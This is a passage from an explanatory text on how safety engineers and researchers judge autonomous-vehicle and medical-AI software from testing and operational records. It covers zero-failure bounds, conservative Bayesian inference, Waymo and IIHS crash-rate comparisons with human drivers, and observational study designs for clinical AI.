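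Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale, but their time estimates depend on the fleet of 100 cars. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Such a fleet would pass 275 million miles in about five months. Driving enough miles is therefore much harder before a large rollout than during one, and Waymo's driverless fleet has already driven far enough for researchers to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. During a rollout, however, passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while the evidence is collected.

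### Limits of a clean record

Aircraft software must meet much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

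Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend had continued, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years.

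Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a failure-free period implies about the next one. They imagined an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, which they modelled by treating all rates as equally plausible. After a clean period of length t₀, the observer's probability of going a further period t without failure is:

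t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The chance is 50% when the period ahead is as long as the period already completed. After 10 million miles without a death, this observer would give the car a 91% chance of completing another million without one, a 50% chance of completing another 10 million, and a 9% chance of completing another 100 million.

This is compatible with 95% confidence in the zero-failure bound, because a car whose true death rate was exactly at the bound would cause three deaths, on average, over the next equally long period. Similarly, a hospital that has run new software for a year without a serious failure, and has no other reason to trust it, should not be surprised by one in the second year.

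Most observers know something about the design, the tests and the maker's earlier products, and this knowledge can justify more optimism. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this but argued that very high confidence after a feasible amount of testing requires very strong prior beliefs, which need evidence of their own. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still stood by the argument but rejected the fixed numerical ceilings that other writers had attributed to them. The level of dependability that engineers can show varies with the system and the evidence available.

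Matching human drivers is also a much easier standard to meet than the one for aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, about 270 times the commonly quoted aircraft target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A large fleet can therefore gather useful evidence about road deaths within years, if that evidence still applies to the cars on the road.

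### Proven-in-use arguments

Safety standards let engineers use past operation as evidence of safety if strict conditions are met. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, calls for documented experience with a specific configuration in any proven-in-use argument. A separate annex explains the statistics for software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that this annex is guidance, not a requirement.

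Ladkin (2015) reports in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that the annex uses the zero-failure bound. The standard has four safety integrity levels, which set how reliable a safety function must be. For a function that runs continuously, the least demanding level corresponds to 300,000 hours without failure at 95% confidence. The most demanding corresponds to 300 million hours, or about a year of operation by 34,000 machines.

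Hours of operation without failure count as evidence only if the chance of failure stays constant, future inputs resemble past ones and somebody detects every failure. Engineers must also rule out hidden influences on the record. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation without jamming would not have revealed the dependence.

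These statistics suit some medical AI better than they suit a car. Software that returns to its starting state after each scan it reads produces a series of separate trials, whereas a car's decisions depend on its earlier ones, so one error can make another more likely a second later.

#### An unchanged system

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and receives new driving software every month. If each version is judged only on its own miles, none will ever have more than 10 million. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper limit on each version's death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the rate for human drivers. The company could have driven a billion miles in total and still be unable to claim much about the safety of the software now in its cars.

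Adding together the miles driven by different software versions assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous. A maker might defend this assumption by pointing to a falling rate of disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against using such trends to judge safety. The latest update may break the trend, and nobody will know until failures accumulate. Safety drivers may also pay less attention as the software improves and miss dangers they would once have caught.

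Pooling is easier to justify when a simple, separate safety system can stop the car whatever the main software does. If that system prevents most accidents and never changes, the accident rate may stay fairly stable when the main software is updated. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an approximation, because new driving software can create dangers that the safety system has not had to handle before.

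A hospital can keep the same version of its scan software for longer, but even then a new scanner or a change in how staff respond to alerts can alter the system's failure rate.

#### The same conditions of use

If a self-driving car drives a billion miles without failure in a city where it never snows, that record does not show how safely it drives on snow. Suppose its owner moves it to a city where 1% of driving is on snow, and it causes one death per million miles driven on snow. Snow alone would then add one death per 100 million miles of total driving, which is nearly as high as the overall death rate for human drivers.

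Ladkin gives the example of critical software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the old setting but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail repeatedly despite its clean history. For scan software, the equivalent could be an implant or a scanner setting that the first hospital never used.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act physically, likewise warns against presuming that evidence remains valid after a material change in the task or configuration. The old record may still be useful if engineers can identify what differs and test it. For example, a hospital could run the software on its own stored scans before relying on it.

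#### Reliable detection of failures

A road death is hard to miss, but a bleed that software overlooked may be discovered only if a radiologist later reviews the scan. When many failures go unreported, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. A hospital that wants to use the zero-failure bound should therefore compare the software's results for all scans, or a random sample of them, with a reliable diagnosis.

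Failures are also hard to detect when a safety system intervenes. For example, a monitor may brake because it judges the car's planned path to be dangerous. If no crash follows, the monitor may have prevented one or braked unnecessarily. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how they model the other road users.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that analysts can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that omit the type of failure, even when they try to use those logs cautiously. In the paper's example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers, but a log might record only that four decisions were wrong.

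### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything engineers knew before the system went into use. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge by starting from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updating it as evidence comes in. But few engineers can justify a complete distribution. If they choose a convenient curve, its shape adds assumptions they cannot defend, and those assumptions may determine the result when there are few or no failures.

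Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. Engineers state only the beliefs they can support, such as "we are 80% confident that the failure rate is below our design goal". Many prior distributions fit that statement. For each question, the method reports the least favourable answer that any of them gives.

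Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that its scan software attaches results to the wrong patient less than once in 10,000 scans. The maker's design goal was once in a million, and engineers are 80% confident that the software meets it. The least favourable prior gives 80% probability to an error rate of exactly one in a million and 20% to a rate just above one in 10,000, where software that fails the hospital's requirement is hardest to tell apart from software that meets the design goal.

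After 15,700 scans without an error, good software would have had about a 98% chance of producing such a record, and bad software about a 21% chance. Multiplying by the starting beliefs gives 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784 for good software and 0.20 × 0.21 = 0.042 for bad. The good share is now 0.784 ÷ 0.826, or 95%. In general, for small failure rates, the number of failure-free scans or miles needed is:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ (p − ε)

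Here c is the confidence required, θ the starting confidence that the system meets its goal, p the rate to be claimed and ε the design goal. For the hospital's software, the results are:

| Starting confidence in the design goal | Error-free scans needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 43,700 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 80% | 15,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

The zero-failure bound would require about 30,000 scans. Prior knowledge reduces that number only if it is strong enough, and a sceptic needs more.

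Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND problem, assuming a design goal 100 times safer than human drivers. If they started out 90% confident that the cars met this goal, they needed 69 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers. If they started out 10% confident, they needed 476 million miles.

Most of the confidence in the 69-million-mile case comes from the starting belief, since the driving raises it only from 90% to 95%. Anyone who started at 95% would need no miles. The argument therefore depends on having good grounds, before the cars enter service, for believing that they are probably 100 times safer than human drivers.

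Zhao and colleagues suggest that such grounds could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and from the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini show that the record of similar systems is hard to use. If a development process has produced n products and all met the goal, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of meeting it too. That probability reaches 90% only after eight products have all met the goal, and confirming that each one met such a strict goal would itself take a vast amount of operation. Simulation can add evidence, but He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, warn that differences between simulators and the real world can lead engineers to underestimate risk.

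*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) presents the method as a way to combine test results with prior confidence in a safety case. Because the method makes the starting belief visible, a regulator can ask for the evidence behind the 90% and recalculate the mileage with a lower figure.

With 90% starting confidence, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion under the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for records with failures. The increase is this large because engineers must also state the lowest failure rate they consider possible, and the example uses one death per million billion miles. After a death, the least favourable prior puts all the good cars at that floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the cars are bad. Raising the floor a thousandfold lowers the requirement to about 920 million miles.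 Nobody can measure the floor directly, so a regulator should check how much the answer depends on it.

### Carrying evidence to a new version

Software makers need a way to use the record of one version when assessing the next. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to do this. In their method, engineers state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same mathematics applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

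In one example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, the old version's whole record counts for it too, and it needs no further testing. If they are 99% confident, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million, more than the old version needed with no earlier record.

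The last figure follows from the different starting beliefs, although it looks absurd. Engineers had direct evidence that the old version probably met its design goal. For the new version, they have only the belief that it is no worse than the old one, with a 20% chance that this is wrong. A maker with direct evidence about the new version should use that too.

A longer record for the old version can make the new one harder to approve. At first, more miles without failure help the case for both versions. Eventually, they show that the old version is extremely safe, but more of its driving can't rule out that the new one is much worse than its predecessor and also worse than a human driver.

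Makers already argue informally that a new product is no worse than an old one, as with Zhao and colleagues' example of "substantially equivalent" medical devices, as in the 510(k) route. In their calculation, the result depends heavily on how strong that claim is. Engineers can support the claim by running the new version on recorded situations that the old one handled safely, but those situations may not include the ones in which the new version fails. Other researchers have extended the method for new versions with little record of their own. According to Salako and Muhammad, one extension combines evidence from earlier operation with prior confidence that the software is free of faults.

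An update meant to fix a fault needs the same scrutiny. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the original, and that some large systems reach a stage where further fixes are as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Bishop is more hopeful, arguing that engineers can calculate an upper bound on the expected number of accidents if they correct faults once failures reveal them and other defences stop some failures from becoming accidents. This bound could be much lower than one that assumes faults are never fixed, but it depends on how reliably engineers diagnose and repair them.

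Operators can also limit the harm while evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed confidence bootstrapping, in which an operator starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation continues. At each stage, the operator aims for enough confidence in the next stretch of driving, without having to prove safety over the fleet's whole lifetime.

A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and make the least favourable assumption about the remaining 10%. After any period without failure, the chance of another equally long one is at least 97%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. No car is entirely free of danger, so engineers would instead have to believe that its failure rate is negligible over the planned distance. If the operator updates the software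 during the rollout, engineers must also show that the new version is no worse before they can rely on the miles already driven.

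## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers from crash records

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that these cars had 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

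These percentages are the main evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Calculating one requires the number of crashes and the miles driven for both groups. Companies, police and traffic agencies collect these figures for different purposes, so most of the work is making them comparable.

### The Standing General Order

Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA introduced the requirement in 2021, mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

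A company must report a crash on a public road if its automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. It has five days to do so if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Less severe crashes go into monthly reports. The company must report even an unverified allegation of a crash. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

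Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report any property damage, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. They now report a minor crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if their car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. The number of reports may therefore fall after June 2025 even if the cars drive no more safely.

The new threshold also excludes some crashes with slight injuries. If another driver bumps a driverless car from behind, causes $600 of damage and complains of a sore neck but does not go to hospital, the order's wording does not require the company to report the crash. Waymo states that the order covers every crash with an alleged injury, so it may report such cases anyway. Its cars also carry expensive sensors, so even a light collision can cost more than $1,000 to repair.

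Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, explains that a company may report more crashes than another simply because its cars drive many more miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies do not.

### Building the human benchmark

Crash counts for human drivers come from state databases of police reports, and their mileage comes from official traffic estimates. Waymo uses data from the counties where it operates, includes only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways because its driverless cars have covered too few miles on them for a comparison.

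A fair comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes for both driverless cars and human drivers. If two human-driven cars each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless fleet usually supplies only one of the vehicles in a collision, so its rate should be compared with one per 100 miles. In 2022, vehicles in the US travelled 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and using the lower figure for human drivers would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

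To match police practice, Waymo also excludes crashes in which its car was legally parked, and collisions between others to which its car may have contributed without touching anyone. Excluding these no-contact crashes could hide a danger if the cars' behaviour made other drivers swerve into each other. However, police databases also do not count human-driven cars that touched nobody.

The next adjustment is for location, because taxis do not drive everywhere equally. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. The county average is then 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown needs a higher benchmark:

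0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 crashes per million miles

Waymo makes this adjustment for small areas of each city. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

People do not report every crash to the police, while driverless-car companies face penalties for failing to report one. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the police-recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo applies this correction to crashes with any injury but not to those with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which makes the latter comparisons less favorable to its cars. The correction is uncertain because underreporting varies from place to place, but most of the reduction in injury crashes remains without it, at about 74% instead of 82%.

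### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo publishes crash rates, percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The figure for serious injuries comes from very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 94.82%. If human drivers would have had B crashes, then 0.9482 × B = 55, so B is about 58 and Waymo's cars had three. The figures for individual cities also imply three, with one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

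A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have affected a count of three. Its upper end is the expected number of crashes, m, at which a fleet would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Under the Poisson distribution:

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025, so m = 8.77

The lower end is 0.62, at which three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by 58 gives 1% and 15% of the human benchmark, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

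Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, but there are so few crashes that misclassifying a handful would matter. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. Three more serious crashes would double the count and lower the reduction to 90%. The evidence from single cities is even weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 in the 8.6 million miles its cars drove there. At that rate, they would have had none about 15% of the time.

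Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even with no deaths, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed, using the zero-failure bound. Waymo's researchers have instead simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend on how realistic the simulation was.

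#### Differences between cities and crash types

How much lower a driverless fleet's crash rate appears depends on the human drivers it is compared with, as well as on the cars. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmarks were 6.71 and 2.49, so the reductions were 90% and 65%. Measured against the Los Angeles benchmark, the San Francisco fleet's reduction would be only 73%.

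Waymo's cars did best in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. Front-to-rear collisions made up almost half of their injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, or 48% fewer. The cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern over 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Crashes with any injury, with airbag deployment, and with serious injury or death were all less frequent than among human drivers, and the differences were statistically significant. Intersection crashes with injuries were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of 11 crash types was significantly more common.

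Almost four-fifths of the miles in the June 2026 total came after that study, so the total mainly reflects recent versions of the software, though it is still an average over many versions. In its first 71.1 million miles, the fleet had 34 crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle. The current figures imply about 46 more in the following 200 million miles, roughly half the earlier rate. Better software may explain the fall, but so may expansion to other cities or changes in Waymo's method.

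#### Average drivers and attentive drivers

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars. This is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the cars would prevent by replacing today's driving. The comparison does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, and nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

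The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, so being newer explains little of their advantage.

### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published an independent comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place.

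This left 736 crashes. The researchers read the companies' accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had inflated, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not enough.

According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo's vehicles were in 89 of them, and 64 of those 89 happened with no human driver, over about 50 million driverless miles. Those 64 amount to 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places and years. Treating the 64 as a Poisson count gives an interval of roughly 59% to 75% for the reduction, though this ignores uncertainty about which crashes people would have reported.

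The results differ sharply from Waymo's in some cities:

| Area | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| All areas studied | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

Much of the difference arises because IIHS included crashes that damaged property without hurting anyone. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as the 82% Waymo found for a similar outcome. The results are this close even though the studies cover different periods and use different methods.

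Underreporting also biases the IIHS comparison against Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but compared these with only the crashes that human drivers did report. If human drivers left a quarter of the crashes that met this standard unreported, the true reduction would be 76%, not 68%.

Location probably explains part of the gap in San Francisco. IIHS used mileage figures for whole regions, whereas Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the areas where its cars drive most. A fleet concentrated in dense streets will look worse when compared with a regional average. The 35% figure is also to be expected if the cars have many minor collisions but seldom injure anyone.

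The Austin result is weak evidence in either direction. Waymo began limited service there only in 2024, so IIHS had few crashes to count. If a fleet has four crashes where human drivers would have had four, its true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% lower than theirs to more than twice as high.

IIHS president David Harkey said the driverless cars in the study were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the reporting system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Reading accounts by hand takes too long as fleets grow, and Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable.

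### Comparing the mix of crashes

Researchers need a company's mileage to calculate how often its cars crash, but they can study which kinds of crash other companies' cars have without it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses 2,450 crashes that operators of automated driving systems (ADS) reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2026. A language model sorted the written accounts into the government's standard crash types. Jang then compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers.

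Driverless-car companies report smaller bumps than the public does, so Jang repeated the comparison under several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted only differences that appeared under all of them. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The result for turning crashes is less certain because it depends more on how well the language model classified them.

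A smaller share of single-vehicle crashes does not necessarily mean a lower rate. A fleet with the usual number of single-vehicle crashes and five times the usual number of rear-end collisions would also have a smaller share. For Waymo, at least, IIHS also found a lower rate, with 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile.

Jang also examined which vehicle struck the other in rear-end collisions. Among human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is one. For driverless cars it was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), so other vehicles hit them from behind about eight times for every time they rear-ended another vehicle.

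That ratio would also be low if driverless cars braked abruptly and caused other drivers to run into them. But Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, and Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did. This is evidence against abrupt braking as the main explanation.

About 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger to be hurt, which complicates comparisons of injuries. In the crashes that Jang used to compare injuries, someone was injured in 28% of crashes of driverless cars and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars.

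Waymo answers that an airbag inflates whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good reason to think empty cars explain little of the 82% figure.

### The RAVE checklist

In 2024, researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities met in Washington to agree on how to evaluate driverless cars from crash records. They produced 15 recommendations, which *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) divides into three groups. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.

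Researchers should use matching crash and exposure data for driverless cars and human drivers. They should test any remaining bias or make assumptions unfavourable to the driverless cars. They should also prefer outcomes they can measure directly, transform the data only when this helps overcome a limitation or answer a new question, and state the uncertainty of their estimates.

For transparency, researchers should cite every data source, summarise the data for both driverless cars and human drivers, describe how the driverless cars were deployed, document each step of the analysis and state its limitations. When interpreting results, they should build on earlier research, ask a specific question, draw only conclusions that the study's design supports, be careful about extending findings from minor crashes to severe ones, and give rates as crashes per mile.

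Comparing crashes per mile, rather than miles between crashes, prevents a common misreading. Suppose human drivers in one city average 750,000 miles between crashes and driverless cars average a million. In another city, the figures are 250,000 and 500,000. Driverless cars go 250,000 miles farther between crashes in both cities, but their crash rate is 25% lower than that of human drivers in the first city and 50% lower in the second.

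Waymo did not correct the serious-injury benchmark for underreporting, which follows the checklist's advice to prefer unfavourable assumptions. Minor and fatal crashes have different causes, so the checklist's advice on severity is a reason not to estimate lives saved from Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. Waymo employees helped write the checklist, so following it does not prove independence, but their co-authors included IIHS researchers who later checked the company's record.

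### Four mismatches between data and claims

People can claim too much even from careful studies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four mismatches that arise when people compare systems using data collected for regulators or daily operations.

A construct mismatch occurs when the measured event does not capture the quality people claim to measure. Waymo states that its cars are safer than human drivers, and specifies that this means fewer crashes of a given severity per mile. A crash rate excludes traffic violations that cause no crash, and Waymo cars have illegally passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone. A reader who overlooks Waymo's qualification may take the claim to mean that the cars also obey traffic law.

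An exposure mismatch arises when people compare counts without allowing for the amount of use. IIHS judged 89 of Waymo's crashes and 10 of Zoox's to be police-reportable, but Zoox does not publish its mileage, so its lower count does not show that it is safer.

Even when mileage is known, a driverless taxi service's effect on the total number of crashes depends on the travel it replaces as well as its crash rate per mile. Waymo's cars have an 82% lower rate of injury crashes per mile, so if they replace human-driven cars, they would have to drive more than five miles for each mile replaced before injury crashes increased. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the taxi ride adds some risk of a road crash from the first mile. The lower crash rate therefore does not support Waymo's argument that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised total driving by more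 than 80%.

A domain mismatch occurs when people apply a result outside the conditions that produced it. Waymo argues that its record builds confidence that it will achieve similar results in new areas. That is reasonable for another warm city with similar streets, but the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall and the comparison excludes freeways, so it offers little support for a claim about snowy freeways.

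Crash records can be mismatched because organisations detect and record events differently. Makers of driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human driver, may learn of a crash only if the owner tells them, while driverless cars send detailed data to their operators. A shorter list of crashes may therefore reflect poorer detection.

Operators often tow an automated car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight, so towing can be a misleading measure of crash severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as severe, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. No reversing crashes remained among the severe ones when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

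### Company evidence and independent checks

Lin and colleagues observe that the people with the best access to a system's data are often the least independent. Waymo reports its own mileage, writes the accounts of its crashes and employs the researchers behind many of the published comparisons. Peer reviewers can examine the method but have no practical way to verify how far the cars drove.

IIHS selected crashes independently and reached almost the same result for injuries, but it also relied on Waymo's mileage. The cars' rate of injury crashes would reach the human benchmark only if they had driven less than about 49 million miles, instead of the 271.3 million Waymo reported. Waymo also publishes the identifiers of the crash reports it used, so others can repeat its counts and challenge its exclusions.

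The companies' written accounts of crashes deserve more suspicion. Jang examined 26 collisions in which data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. From the written accounts, the language model reached the same conclusion in only seven, so Jang used the contact data to compare rear-end collisions. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag inflated, the model classified 20 as too minor to report to the police, because the accounts did not mention the airbag.

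Companies may ask NHTSA to keep a crash report's narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain. NHTSA withholds this information while it considers the request. Without the narrative, researchers may be unable to tell how a crash happened, and they need the software version to check whether crashes became more common after an update.

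Waymo's record is also weak evidence about its competitors, whose cars have different sensors and software and drive on different streets. Scanlon and colleagues warn against generalising from one manufacturer to another. A study of "driverless cars" may in practice cover only Waymo, because Waymo enters "none" in the field for the type of driver, while Cruise listed a remote operator. A researcher who selected crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

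When Jang used a broader definition and then removed the dominant operator, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles in rear-end collisions was 0.14, close to the figure for all companies. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.45, and the ratio combined companies that may perform very differently. The ratio also does not measure how often any of their cars crash. Calculating that would require their mileage, which those companies do not publish.

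## Observational studies of medical AI in routine use

Clinicians often choose which patients they use an AI system on, which makes the system's record hard to interpret. If doctors consult a program mainly about puzzling cases, those patients may fare worse than others even if the program helps. For this reason, evidence from observational studies usually starts at low certainty under GRADE, and researchers must account for such differences between patients in the design or the analysis.

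### Four designs and their main biases

A before-and-after study compares a hospital's results before and after it installed a system. Its main bias comes from other changes over the same period, such as in staffing, patients or the season. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that the share of women recalled for further tests fell by 20% after a Danish breast screening programme introduced AI and rose by 13% after a Spanish one did. Either change may be due to how the programme set up its AI or to something unrelated. Researchers can reduce the bias by tracking the trend for many months before and after installation, or by also following a similar hospital that did not install the system.

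A comparison of users with non-users covers a single period, so a general trend affects both groups. Its main bias is selection, because the patients or clinicians who use the AI differ from those who do not. To reduce this bias, analysts often compare patients with similar propensity scores. A patient's propensity score is the estimated probability that a clinician would use the AI on that patient, given recorded facts such as age. This method cannot adjust for unrecorded reasons for using the AI.

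In a local validation, a hospital runs the software on its own records and checks the predictions against what happened to the patients. The main bias is that records contain a reliable diagnosis only for patients whom doctors investigated. If the software marks a shadow on a mammogram that the radiologists dismissed, there is no biopsy to check it against, and a correct alert may be counted as false. Long follow-up partly solves this. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, and the software flagged 25% of the cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds.

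Local validation can expose a badly set threshold before it harms patients, though it cannot show whether doctors would have acted on the alerts. The 2026 review describes a British programme where the maker's recommended threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines.

Target trial emulation starts with the protocol of a trial that researchers would have liked to run. They specify who could join, which strategies they would compare, when follow-up would start and what they would measure, and then analyse existing records as if they came from that trial. This prevents some serious mistakes about timing. Suppose 1,000 patients enter hospital and 20 die before anyone can consult an AI program. Doctors later consult it for half of the 980 survivors, and 10 patients in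 each half die. A careless analyst who classifies patients by whether a doctor ever used the program would find these death rates:

With AI: 10 ÷ 490 = 2.0%

Without AI: (10 + 20) ÷ 510 = 5.9%

The program appears to cut deaths by two-thirds even though it had no effect. A trial would have assigned patients on arrival, so the analyst must classify them by something that was already fixed when they arrived, such as whether their ward had the program.

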